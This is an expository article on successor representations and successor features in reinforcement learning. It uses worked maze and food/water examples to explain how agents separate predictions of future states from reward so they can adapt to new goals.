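# Successor representations and successor features: predicting the future separately from reward

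## Rewards, policies and value, and what it means to change an agent's goal

The successor representation and successor features are two ways for a learning agent to store predictions about its future. A successor representation gives, for each starting state, how often the agent should expect to visit every other state. Successor features are the same kind of prediction for measured properties of states, such as whether a place contains food. Neither includes reward. To judge how well its current behavior serves a goal, the agent multiplies the stored predictions by a set of numbers that represent the goal. When the goal changes, it can keep the predictions and change only the numbers. Engineers use the idea to move artificial agents from one task to another, and neuroscientists use it to model decisions, navigation and memory. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues,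 2024) reviews both literatures.

Successor representations and successor features address the practical question of whether an agent's goals can change without the agent relearning how its world works. Researchers discuss this question using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about agents that learn from reward.

### States, rewards and policies in a six-state maze

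At each step, an agent in state s of its environment takes an action a and moves to the next state s′. Real agents often see only part of their surroundings, but *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the usual simplification, in which the agent's observations fully reveal the state. If the next state also depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for what follows.

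An example is a maze with six states: A, B, C, X, Y and Z. The agent starts at A, where it can go left to B or right to C. From B it can go left to X or right to Y. C leads only to Z. The episode ends when the agent reaches X, Y or Z.

The dynamics, written P(s′|s,a), are the probabilities of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. This maze is deterministic, so P(B|A,left) = 1 and P(C|A,left) = 0.

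The reward function r(s) assigns a number to each state. Here r(X) = 10, r(Y) = 0 and r(Z) = 5, and the states on the way to them have reward 0.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. For example, a policy could be to always go left, or to toss a coin at every junction.

In this framework the reward function is the goal. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call this the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. They defend it mainly by how well it has worked in practice. For example, a designer can give a robot −1 for every step it spends in a maze if the goal is to leave quickly, or +1 for each empty can if the goal is to collect them. They also insist that the reward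 should convey what the designer wants, not how to achieve it. If the designer follows this rule, changing the goal changes only r and leaves P the same.

Rewards that arrive later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay, so the total the agent tries to maximise, its return, is

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

Discounting keeps this sum finite even when the agent acts forever. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The maze also uses γ = 0.9. From A, going left twice reaches X and is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Going right reaches Z after two steps and is worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05.

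Authors differ on when discounting starts. The formula above counts the present state's reward in full, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) does. Sutton and Barto, and Carvalho and colleagues, start with the reward that follows the first action and count that in full, which would make the left-left route worth 9 instead of 8.1. Both conventions rank the routes in the maze the same way, but anyone comparing formulas across papers will find extra factors of γ.

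### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

E stands for the average over any randomness in the dynamics or the policy. A related quantity, Q^π(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q is the more convenient of the two for choosing actions, because the agent can take the available action with the highest Q.

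The superscript π is there because a state's value depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at B, so that it reaches X half the time and Y half the time. Going left from A is now worth 0.81 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0) = 4.05, the same as going right. This value changed only because the agent will act differently at B. Sutton and Barto give a larger example on a five-by-five grid, where the same square is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random and 24.4 to one that moves as well as possible.

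Values at neighbouring states constrain each other. The value of a state equals the reward there plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next, averaged over the possibilities:

V^π(s) = r(s) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

This is the Bellman equation, and it turns a sum over the whole future into a relation between one step and the next. For the policy that always goes left, V(X) = 10, so V(B) = 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(A) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. There is one such equation per state, which makes a system with as many equations as unknowns, and for a fixed policy the system is linear. To find the values of the best possible policy, one replaces the average over actions with a maximum:

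V(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

### Learning value by temporal differences

The Bellman equation requires P, which an agent dropped into an unfamiliar maze does not have. Temporal-difference learning gets round this by using each observed step as a sample. When the agent moves from s to s′, it compares its old estimate for s with the reward it found there plus its discounted estimate for s′, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum:

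δ = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)
V(s) ← V(s) + α δ

The quantity δ is the prediction error, and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate.

Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 1, and the agent always goes left. On the first run, δ is nonzero only at X, and V(X) rises to 10. On the second run, the agent steps from B into a state it now values at 10, so V(B) becomes 9. On the third run, V(A) becomes 8.1 because V(B) is now 9. After that, every δ is zero. When outcomes vary by chance, the agent needs a smaller α to average over the noise, and the values take many more runs to spread back to A.

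That spread is part of why neuroscientists took up the algorithm. Sutton and Barto describe recordings that Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues made from dopamine neurons in monkeys. At first, the neurons fired in bursts when a drop of juice arrived. After training, they fired in response to the light that signaled the juice, and their activity dropped below its resting level when the expected juice did not come. The prediction error δ follows the same pattern.

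To learn which actions are best, an agent can apply the rule to Q directly. The usual version, Q-learning, is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

and under standard conditions on the learning rate, and provided that the agent keeps trying every action, it converges on the values of the best policy. In the maze it ends with 8.1 for left and 4.05 for right at A, 9 for left and 0 for right at B, and 4.5 for the only way out of C. An agent with those five numbers needs nothing else in order to behave perfectly.

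### Stored values and stored models

Now suppose the rewards at X and Z are swapped, so that X gives 5 and Z gives 10, and the agent learns this by visiting X and Z without travelling there from A. Going right is now the better choice at A, but the Q-learning agent still goes left, because its action values at A are based on the old rewards and its experience at X and Z has not updated them.

Even with α at 1, the agent has to go left twice before its value for left at A falls to 4.05, and right twice before its value for right rises to 8.1. The reward function changed in only two places, but every stored value along both routes was out of date. Carvalho and colleagues make the general point that a local change in the environment alters a stored value function non-locally, because each value depends on events far in the future.

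Researchers call this kind of agent model-free. It stores long-run values, or just a policy, but no record of what leads where. A model-based agent stores the one-step dynamics P and the reward function r, and computes values from them when needed. After the swap, it changes two entries in r, applies the Bellman equation backwards from the ends of the maze, and goes right on its first attempt. Sutton and Barto make the same comparison with an imaginary rat in a maze with two turns. If the experimenter places the rat in the best goal box and it finds the reward there cut from 4 to 1, a rat that plans will head for the next-best box, worth 3, on its next run. A rat that relies on stored action values has to run the maze again, possibly many times, before its choice changes.

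Planning requires computation each time the agent makes a choice. In the maze, this is only five one-step look-aheads, one for each action in each junction, but larger problems need much more. Value iteration sweeps over all the states, applying the Bellman equation with the maximum, until the values settle. Each sweep takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states, so a thousand states and four actions require about four million. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated in 2018 that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers thousands of years. An agent can consider only the states it might reach from its current one, as game-playing programs do when they search ahead, but with two choices at each step there are over a million different routes twenty steps long. These programs therefore search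 selectively and use stored, learned values to judge positions they do not explore further. Errors in the agent's model also carry over into its plans.

An agent can do the computation when it is less busy. In the Dyna architecture, which Richard Sutton devised and Russek and colleagues discuss, the agent stores values as a model-free agent does, but between real steps it replays remembered or simulated transitions and runs the temporal-difference update on each. With enough replay, its values match those of a planner. Until then, it acts on old values, so Dyna mostly postpones the computation a new goal requires rather than removing it.

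### What changes when the goal changes

Suppose an agent has trained under one reward function r and then receives a new one, r′, over the same states. Which of its stored quantities are still correct? Which must it relearn, and from how much new experience? How much computation does it need before it can act well under r′?

When the rewards change, a model-free agent's stored values become wrong wherever the new rewards matter. It needs new experience in the environment to relearn them, but it does very little computation per choice. A model-based agent keeps its transition model P and has nothing to relearn once it has the new rewards r′, but it must plan again. The successor representation, which stores long-run predictions of state visits without including reward, falls between the two.

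It matters here whether the agent is given r′ or has to discover it. A programmer can write in a new reward function, but an animal or a person in a laboratory usually has to experience the new rewards first, and the experimenter must arrange this so that it reveals as little as possible about the coming choice. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on people that used this kind of design. Participants learned complete sequences of states that ended in rewards, then relearned only the later part, starting partway along. Finally, they chose between the starting points, which they had not seen since the change. A purely model-free learner can then choose correctly only by luck, however fast it learns, because no experience has connected the start with the new ending. Russek and colleagues stress that this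 difference between kinds of agent is categorical and not a matter of learning speed.

Such an experiment can make three kinds of change. In reward revaluation, the rewards change, but neither the connections between states nor the best later choices do. In transition revaluation, the connections change and the rewards stay the same. In policy revaluation, only the rewards change, but in a way that makes a different later choice the best one. The maze allows all three, with the agent revisiting everything except A before it has to choose there again.

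| Test | What changes | Best return going left from A | Best return going right from A | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting maze | X = 10, Y = 0, Z = 5 | 8.1 | 4.05 | left, then left |
| Reward revaluation | X = 5, Z = 10 | 4.05 | 8.1 | right |
| Transition revaluation | left from B now leads to Z; C now leads to X | 4.05 | 8.1 | right |
| Policy revaluation | X = 0, Y = 10 | 8.1 | 4.05 | left, then right |

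Reward and transition revaluation have the same correct answer, which makes the pair useful. A planner gets both right, and an agent with only old values for A gets both wrong. Carvalho and colleagues point out that any blend of the two would also show equal preferences after either change. A learner that does better on one test than the other is probably storing something else. In similar, earlier experiments by Edward Tolman with rats in mazes, a reward appeared in a place the animal had already explored, or a barrier blocked the route it had learned.

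Policy revaluation is the subtlest of the three because the best first move does not change. The agent should still go left at A, but it should now turn right at B instead of left. A model-free agent that chooses from its old values goes left at A, which happens to be correct, then turns left again at B and collects nothing. Another agent might know the new rewards exactly but still expect to turn left at B. That mistaken expectation about its own behavior leads it to value the left branch at 0.81 × 0 = 0 and the right branch at 4.05, so it goes right and gives up half of the 8.1 it could have had.

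## The successor representation as a prediction of which states will be visited

The successor representation comes from Peter Dayan's *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). Dayan was working on generalization between states, which means using what an agent learns in one state to judge another. An agent that keeps a separate value for every state learns nothing about a state before visiting it. In a large world it cannot visit every state, so it has to give similar values to similar states, and this requires a way to decide which states are similar. Dayan proposed that two states are similar when similar states follow them, and that similar states should have similar representations. He showed that temporal-difference learning, which was already used to learn values, could also learn these representations, and illustrated this with a navigation task.

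In the earlier paper *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, Dayan simulated an agent looking for a goal on a grid with a barrier. Adjacent squares on opposite sides of the barrier can have very different values because the agent needs a detour to get from one to the other. Dayan gave the agent an extra unit for each square and trained each unit to predict how often the agent would visit its square in the future, with later visits counting less. When the agent is at square (3,3), the prediction for the adjacent (3,4) is high and the prediction for the distant (7,11) is low. Predictions for squares across the barrier are also low, even when the squares are adjacent.

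The agent could learn these predictions without any reward. Dayan had in mind experiments in which rats that ran through mazes without reward learned almost as much as rats that received it. He let some agents wander for 6,000 steps before giving them any reward, and reported that they then learned to reach the goal significantly faster.

### Counting future visits

For a fixed policy π, the successor representation M has one entry for each pair of states. The entry M(s,s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the agent should expect if it starts in s and follows π, with each visit shrunk by γ for every step of delay:

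M^π(s,s′) = E[ 1(s₀ = s′) + γ 1(s₁ = s′) + γ² 1(s₂ = s′) + … | s₀ = s ]

The symbol 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Take the six-state maze again, with γ = 0.9 and an agent that goes left at both junctions. Starting from A, the agent is at A now, at B after one step and at X after two. Its row for A is therefore 1 on A, 0.9 on B and 0.81 on X, with zeros elsewhere. The whole matrix is small enough to print:

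| Starting state | A | B | C | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent never reaches C from A under this policy, but the matrix still has a row for C, which describes the states the agent would visit if it started there.

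Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, so their row for A would be 1 on B and 0.9 on X. Multiplying their matrix by γ and adding 1 to each diagonal entry gives the version that also counts the current state.

The entries depend on the policy as well as the maze. In an example grid from Carvalho and colleagues, the entry for one pair of states is 0.16 when the agent moves at random and 0.66 when it takes the shortest path to a goal.

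### The recursion and the matrix form

Nobody has to add up the infinite sum directly. The visits to s′ consist of the present one, if the agent is already at s′, and all later ones. The later visits are the ones that the agent would expect from its next state, each one step further away. To write this as an equation, let P^π(s,s″) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s″ in one step under its policy, which is the dynamics averaged over the actions it might take: P^π(s,s″) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s″|s,a). Then

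M^π(s,s′) = 1(s = s′) + γ Σₛ″ P^π(s,s″) M^π(s″,s′)

This is the Bellman equation with a visit to s′ in place of the reward. In the maze, the row for A equals 1 on A plus 0.9 times the row for B, which gives 0.9 on B and 0.81 on X, as before.

Written for all pairs of states at once, the recursion is M = I + γP^πM, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP^π)M = I, and therefore

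M = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + γ³(P^π)³ + …

The k-th power of P^π holds the probabilities of being in each state after exactly k steps, so the series adds up these probabilities, discounted by γ, for the current step and every later one. The inverse always exists because each row of P^π holds probabilities and γ is below 1, which makes the terms of the series shrink towards zero. *Uncertainty-aware transfer across tasks using hybrid model-based successor feature reinforcement learning* (2023) includes a proof, and its method uses the formula to compute M from a learned one-step model.

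*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes M(s,s′) as the number of paths from s to s′, with each path weighted by its probability and longer paths counting less. The recursion above adds a step at the beginning of each path. The equation M = I + γMP^π also holds, and it adds a step at the end. In the maze, this second equation again gives M(A,X) = 0.81, which is 0.9 times M(A,B) times the probability of stepping from B to X.

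The matrix is older than its use in reinforcement learning. Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context*, point out that it is essentially the fundamental matrix from the theory of Markov chains, which are like Markov decision processes without actions. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) matches it with personalized PageRank, a method from web search that ranks pages by how often a random walker visits them if the walker keeps jumping back to one chosen page. Dayan's original version had no discount factor, judging by *dayan1993*, a set of reading notes on his paper. It covered processes that end in some final state, where the number of visits stays finite anyway. Without discounting, the maze's row for A would be 1 on A, B and X.

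### Learning the matrix from experience

An agent that does not know P^π can learn M by temporal differences. After moving from s to s′, it compares its old row for s with one visit to s plus the discounted row for s′, and moves the old row part of the way:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α [ 1ₛ + γ M(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

Here M(s,·) is the row of M for s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the position of s and zeros elsewhere. The rule has the same form as the one for values, except that the prediction error in square brackets has one number for each state. A positive number means the agent underestimated how often it would visit that state.

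Suppose every entry starts at zero, α is 1 and the agent always goes left. After the first run, the rows for A, B and X each contain only a 1 for the state itself. On the second run, the entry for B in A's row and the entry for X in B's row both become 0.9. On the third run, the entry for X in A's row becomes 0.81, which completes that row. Values took three runs to spread back to A in the same way. The agent would also have to visit C to learn C's row.

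The agent can learn faster with a short memory of where it has been. Gershman and colleagues use a version of the rule in which each visited state stays "eligible" for updating, with its eligibility fading at each step. Every new surprise then changes the rows of all eligible states. In the maze, a single run is enough if eligibility fades only at the rate γ. When the agent arrives at X, B still has an eligibility of 0.9 and A has 0.81, which are exactly the amounts that must be added to their entries for X.

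### Turning visits into value

To compute a state's value, one can group the discounted rewards by the state in which the agent collects them, instead of adding them up in the order in which they arrive. Each state s′ then contributes its reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to it:

V^π(s) = Σₛ′ M^π(s,s′) r(s′)

In matrix form this is V = Mr. For the maze with X = 10, Y = 0 and Z = 5, the row for A gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same value as the Bellman equation gave. The row for B gives 9 and the row for C gives 4.5.

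Dayan's measure of similarity is a good one because, by this formula, two states with nearly the same row must have nearly the same value, whatever the rewards are. Each column of M is the value function when a single state is the goal. For example, the column for X (0.81, 0.9, 0, 1, 0, 0) is the value function the agent would have if the reward were 1 in X and 0 in every other state. The value function for any other rewards is a weighted sum of the columns.

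Suppose the reward at Z rises from 5 to 20. The agent learns this by visiting Z without walking there from A, and it changes one number in r and nothing in M. The row for C now gives C a value of 0.9 × 20 = 18, so going right from A is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. Going left is still worth 8.1, so the agent goes right the next time it is at A. An agent with stored action values would still have 4.05 for going right and would go left. The same matrix also leads to the right choice in the earlier reward revaluation test, where X and Z swap rewards.

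The agent did need to know that going right from A leads to C, but it can avoid needing this by storing predictions that begin with a particular action. M(s,a,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the agent takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The row for going right from A is 1 on A, 0.9 on C and 0.81 on Z, and multiplying it by the new rewards gives a value of 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 without look-ahead.

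The matrix still describes an agent that goes left at A. Once the agent starts going right, the state-only row for A is out of date, and the new policy has its own matrix. The old predictions were good enough to find the best route in this example, but they will not always be.

Russek and colleagues tested the same ability in a larger simulated maze, modelled on Tolman's experiments with rats. Their agent first wandered at random and learned M for that behaviour. They then repeatedly placed it at a rewarded location, so it learned about the reward without travelling there. On its first trial from the starting point, the values it computed led it along the shortest path. A comparison agent that learned ordinary values had to discover the route from scratch, even with one step of look-ahead added. When an algorithm failed one of their tests, no setting of its parameters made it pass.

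Russek and colleagues' agent had to learn the rewards as well as M. It could have averaged the rewards it found in each state, a simpler method that works well if M is already accurate. Instead, it used the ordinary reward prediction error δ to adjust the number attached to each state, in proportion to how strongly it had expected to visit that state. Numbers learned this way produce sensible values even while M is still wrong. The method also interested Russek and colleagues because it uses the kind of error signal that neuroscientists attribute to dopamine neurons, but the resulting agent can respond to a new reward without relearning the routes to it.

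### How much knowledge of the world the matrix holds

Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation "discards information about individual transitions". An agent with M cannot look up what follows a state in one step, because the one-step probabilities are mixed with everything that happens later. But if M is exact, the agent can undo the mixing. Since M = (I − γP^π)⁻¹, inverting M gives back I − γP^π, and therefore

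P^π = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

For the left-left agent in the maze, the row for A in M⁻¹ has 1 in column A and −0.9 in column B. Subtracting this row from the identity matrix's row for A leaves 0.9 in column B, and dividing by the discount factor, 0.9, gives a probability of 1 of moving from A to B.

*Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) points out that, in a deterministic world, subtracting the discounted row for the next state from the current state's row recovers the current state. In the maze, the row for A minus 0.9 times the row for B leaves a 1 on A and 0 everywhere else, and no other row gives this result in place of B's. The agent could therefore work out that B follows A even if it had forgotten making the move.

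The agent recovers P^π, which contains only the transitions its policy makes. Because the agent never turns right, the recovered matrix has no connection from A to C or from B to Y. If the agent had tossed a coin at each junction, the matrix would show that A leads to B or C half of the time each, but not which action leads where. So Carvalho and colleagues are partly right about the state-only matrix, and a planner with nothing else to work with could not plan a new route.

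The version with actions keeps much more. Let M(s,a;s′,a′) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent will be in s′ and take action a′ there, after starting with action a in s. (At X, Y and Z the only action is to stop.) The derivation is the same as before, with pairs of states and actions in place of states, and the inversion now returns the probability of moving from one pair to the next:

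[ (I − M⁻¹) / γ ](s,a;s′,a′) = P(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′)

The policy's probabilities at s′ add up to 1, so summing both sides over the next action a′ removes the policy and leaves P(s′|s,a), the full dynamics, including the results of actions that the policy never chooses. An agent that knows its own policy can also recover these dynamics from the smaller M(s,a,s′).

An exact matrix of this kind therefore holds as much information about the world as a one-step model, but the two differ in what the agent can work out from them with little computation. In the maze, the agent's row for turning right at B has a nonzero entry for Y, and its row for turning left at A has a nonzero entry for B. But that second row has a zero for Y, because the policy turns left at B. If Y became valuable, multiplying the stored rows by the new rewards would not show that the agent should go left and then right. The agent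 would have to recover P and plan with it, or learn new predictions under a new policy.

Recovering P takes a lot of computation, because the number of operations needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, reaching about a billion for a thousand states. It also requires a very accurate M. With γ = 0.99 and episodes that never end, each row of M adds up to 100, while each row of P^π adds up to 1. An error of 1 in a single entry of M is only one percent of the row's total, but it can be as large as the probability the agent is trying to recover. The agent must also have tried the actions its policy avoids, or it will have no accurate predictions for them. The inversion argument therefore applies more to exact matrices than to anything an agent is likely to learn in a large environment.

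Russek and colleagues write that learning M by temporal differences resembles model-free learning but is arguably not really model-free, because M is itself a sort of long-run transition model.

### Comparison with value tables and one-step models

The table below compares the three kinds of agent in a world with 1,000 states and four actions. It uses M(s,a,s′), the version of the successor representation that lets the agent choose actions without look-ahead.

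| | Value table | Successor representation | One-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 4,000 values | 4 million predicted visits and 1,000 rewards | up to 4 million probabilities and 1,000 rewards |
| Update after each real step | one value | one row of 1,000 predictions | the probabilities for one state and action |
| Work for one decision | compare 4 numbers | 4 sums of 1,000 products | about 4 million operations per sweep of value iteration |
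| Response to a new reward in one state | relearn the values on every route to it | change one number | change one number and plan again |

The state-only matrix needs a quarter of the storage, one million entries, but the agent then needs a step of look-ahead to choose.

The table makes the successor representation look slightly better on storage than it usually is, because in most real environments each action leads to only a few possible states. On a grid of 1,000 squares where every move has a definite result, a one-step model needs only 4,000 entries. The successor representation of a wandering agent on the same grid has a nonzero entry for almost every pair of squares, because the agent will eventually reach almost every square. A one-step model is also quicker to learn when moves have definite results, since seeing a move once is enough to know its result, whereas the prediction that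 A leads to X had to spread back through B.

Stored predictions save computation when the agent makes a choice. With γ = 0.9, value iteration needs about 44 sweeps to shrink its error to one percent of its initial size, or roughly 176 million operations if the dynamics are not sparse. The agent with stored predictions does 4,000 multiplications. AIhub's *The successor representation gamma models and infinite horizon prediction* (2021) presents this as a choice about when to do the computation for long predictions. To see more than one step ahead with a one-step model, the agent has to feed its predictions back into the model repeatedly, so small errors build up while it is deciding. The successor representation moves this computation to training, where errors can still spread because the agent learns each row from its current estimate of the row for the next state.

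If the goal never changes, an agent can make the same choices from a value table with a thousandth as many numbers. The successor representation is worth the extra storage when the agent will face many reward functions in a world where the connections between states stay the same.

### The discount factor as a horizon

Every entry of the successor representation M is computed for a particular discount factor γ, whereas a one-step model contains no γ and lets the agent plan with any value. Gershman and colleagues describe γ as setting the size of the window over which the agent predicts future visits. At γ = 0, M is the identity matrix, which contains no information about transitions between states. At γ = 0.9 a visit loses half its weight in about seven steps, and at γ = 0.99 in about 69. In a world that never ends, each row of M sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 discounted visits at γ = 0.9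 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

We can also interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. M(s,s′) is then the expected number of visits to s′ before the episode ends, with no discounting. With γ = 0.9, the episode lasts ten steps on average, counting the first.

The horizon affects which rewards the agent prefers as well as what it predicts. Suppose it can have a reward of 5 one step away or a reward of 10 ten steps away. With γ = 0.9 these are worth 4.5 and about 3.5, so the agent takes the near one. With γ = 0.99 they are worth 4.95 and about 9.0, so it takes the far one. Changing r cannot in general make up for a small γ, because γ is built into M. To use a larger γ, the agent has to learn a second matrix, or recover P^π from the first and compute the second from that, which is only as accurate as the inversion. A planner can change γ directly, although it then needs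 more sweeps, about 460 at γ = 0.99 instead of 44 at γ = 0.9. The agent with a second matrix still decides with 4,000 multiplications, but it has to store another 4 million predictions.

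## Successor features and the goal as a set of weights

An agent with a successor representation has to store a prediction for every pair of states, which soon becomes impossible as the number of states grows. In the four-room environment of *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016), the agent picks up objects and heads for a goal region. It has either collected or not collected each of 12 objects, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Rounding the agent's position to a 10 × 10 grid would still leave 409,600 states, and a matrix with a row and a column for each would have about 168 billion entries. The actual positions are continuous, so no table could list them all.

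The agent does not need most of these entries. The objects belong to three classes, and the class alone determines an object's reward. To value a policy, the agent only has to predict how many objects of each class it will collect and whether it will reach the goal, with later events counting less. These predictions take four numbers for each state and action instead of 409,600. Barreto and colleagues call them successor features. Their agent computes them from 113 numbers describing its position and what it has collected, using 1,808 adjustable parameters for each policy. Nearby positions have similar descriptions, so the agent can also make predictions for positions it has never occupied.

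### Deriving value from features

A feature is a measured property of a transition, which consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. With d features, φ(s,a,s′) is a list of d numbers. Barreto and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(s,a,s′) = φ(s,a,s′)·w

The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The features are the same in every task, and the weights w define the task. The rewards in the six-state maze fit this form if the features depend only on the state the agent is leaving, so that φ(s,a,s′) = φ(s).

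Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on be the features of the agent's successive transitions, starting with action a in state s and following π afterwards. Then

Q^π(s,a) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]
= E[ φ₀·w + γ φ₁·w + γ² φ₂·w + … ]
= E[ (φ₀ + γ φ₁ + γ² φ₂ + …)·w ]
= E[ φ₀ + γ φ₁ + γ² φ₂ + … ]·w
= ψ^π(s,a)·w

The first line is the definition of Q. The second replaces each reward with features and weights, and the third collects the terms that share w. The fourth can move w outside the average because w is the same at every step, whatever happens by chance. If the agent became less thirsty as it drank, w would change and could not be moved outside the average. The last line defines the remaining term, the expected discounted sum of future features, as the successor features ψ^π(s,a).

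Splitting off the first transition, as with value, gives a Bellman equation:

ψ^π(s,a) = E[ φ(s,a,s′) + γ ψ^π(s′,a′) ]

Here a′ is the action that π chooses in s′. The features take the place of the reward, so each component of ψ is the value function of an agent whose only reward is the corresponding feature. An agent with d features learns d value functions at once, all for the same policy.

The successor representation is the case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot code). The discounted sum of these features counts visits, so ψ^π(s,a) is the row M(s,a,·), and w is the list of rewards r(s′). Barreto and colleagues apply the same code to transitions, which would take 72 features in a maze with six states and two actions, but they point out that there is no use for more features than rewarded transitions. If only X, Y and Z ever carry reward, three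 features are enough, and they reproduce three columns of M.

### From hungry to thirsty

Suppose the maze now contains food and water. X has four portions of food, Z has one of food and three of water, and B, on the way to X, has one of water. The features are φ = (food, water), so φ(X) = (4, 0), φ(Z) = (1, 3) and φ(B) = (0, 1), and the other states have (0, 0). The agent's policy is to go left at both junctions, and γ is 0.9.

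Going left from A takes the agent to B after one step and X after two, so ψ(A,left) = 0.9 × (0, 1) + 0.81 × (4, 0) = (3.24, 0.9). Going right takes it through C to Z, so ψ(A,right) = 0.81 × (1, 3) = (0.81, 2.43). A hungry agent might have the weights (1, 0.2) and a thirsty one (0.2, 1).

| First move from A | Predicted food | Predicted water | Value when hungry | Value when thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
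| Left | 3.24 | 0.90 | 3.42 | 1.55 |
| Right | 0.81 | 2.43 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

The hungry agent goes left and the thirsty agent goes right, though both use the same four predictions. Going right is better once a portion of water is worth more than about 1.6 portions of food.

Barreto and colleagues also illustrate changing weights with hunger and thirst, and with a factory whose production is stable while the prices of its goods vary, so that a new list of prices is a new w. Weights can also be negative, as in an example from *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), where a commuter's route to work has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. With weights of −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. On a hungry day the weight on food rises to 1 and the route is worth 2. The agent can make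 this change immediately only because it kept a prediction about food when the weight on food was 0.

### Learning the predictions and learning the weights

The agent has two things to learn. It can learn ψ by temporal differences, with one prediction error per feature:

ψ(s,a) ← ψ(s,a) + α [ φ(s,a,s′) + γ ψ(s′,a′) − ψ(s,a) ]

This is as slow as learning values, because the predictions have to spread back along whole routes in the same way.

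Learning w is much easier because it involves only single steps. The agent looks for the weights that make φ·w closest to the rewards it has observed, usually by minimising the average of (r − φ·w)². This is ordinary linear regression. After each step, it can also adjust its current weights:

w ← w + α (r − φ·w) φ

In the maze, two observations are enough to find the weights if the rewards contain no noise. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 4 at X and 1.6 at Z. Since φ(X) = (4, 0), a portion of food is worth 1. The portion of food at Z accounts for 1 of the 1.6, leaving 0.6 for three portions of water, or 0.2 each. If the same places later give 0.8 and 3.2, the weights have become 0.2 and 1. The agent can make these observations in any order and without walking from A.

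*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) compares agents in a simulated three-dimensional room. One agent already had several policies and their successor features, and learned only w for each new task. It performed well so quickly that its learning was almost invisible on the time scale of the agents that had to learn new value functions.

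The observations do have to cover every feature. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study agents that have a large record of past transitions but can afford to learn the rewards of only a few. They fit w by ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights, and measure how uncertain the predicted reward is for a transition with features φ:

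σ = √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), where Λ = λI + the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled transitions

With λ = 1 and ten labelled transitions, each with one portion of food and no water, the uncertainty about a portion of food falls from 1 to about 0.3, but the uncertainty about a portion of water stays at 1 however many such labels are added. Zhang and colleagues therefore prefer to label transitions that are uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable.

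### Rewards outside the span of the features

The separation between ψ and w is useful only if the rewards have the form φ·w. Barreto and colleagues (2016) call this requirement "not restrictive" because the features can be anything. If one feature is the reward itself, a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the others reproduces the reward exactly.

A designer who knows a reward before the agent learns ψ can use it as a feature, and the component of ψ for that feature is then an ordinary action value. The method in the 2018 paper uses the rewards of several training tasks as the features. In the maze, the agent could store its values under the hungry and thirsty weights instead of its predictions of food and water. For a new task in which a portion of either is worth 1, the reward is 5/6 of the hungry reward plus 5/6 of the thirsty one. The value of going left is then 5/6 × (3.42 + 1.548) = 4.14,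 the same as the 3.24 + 0.9 given by the food and water predictions.

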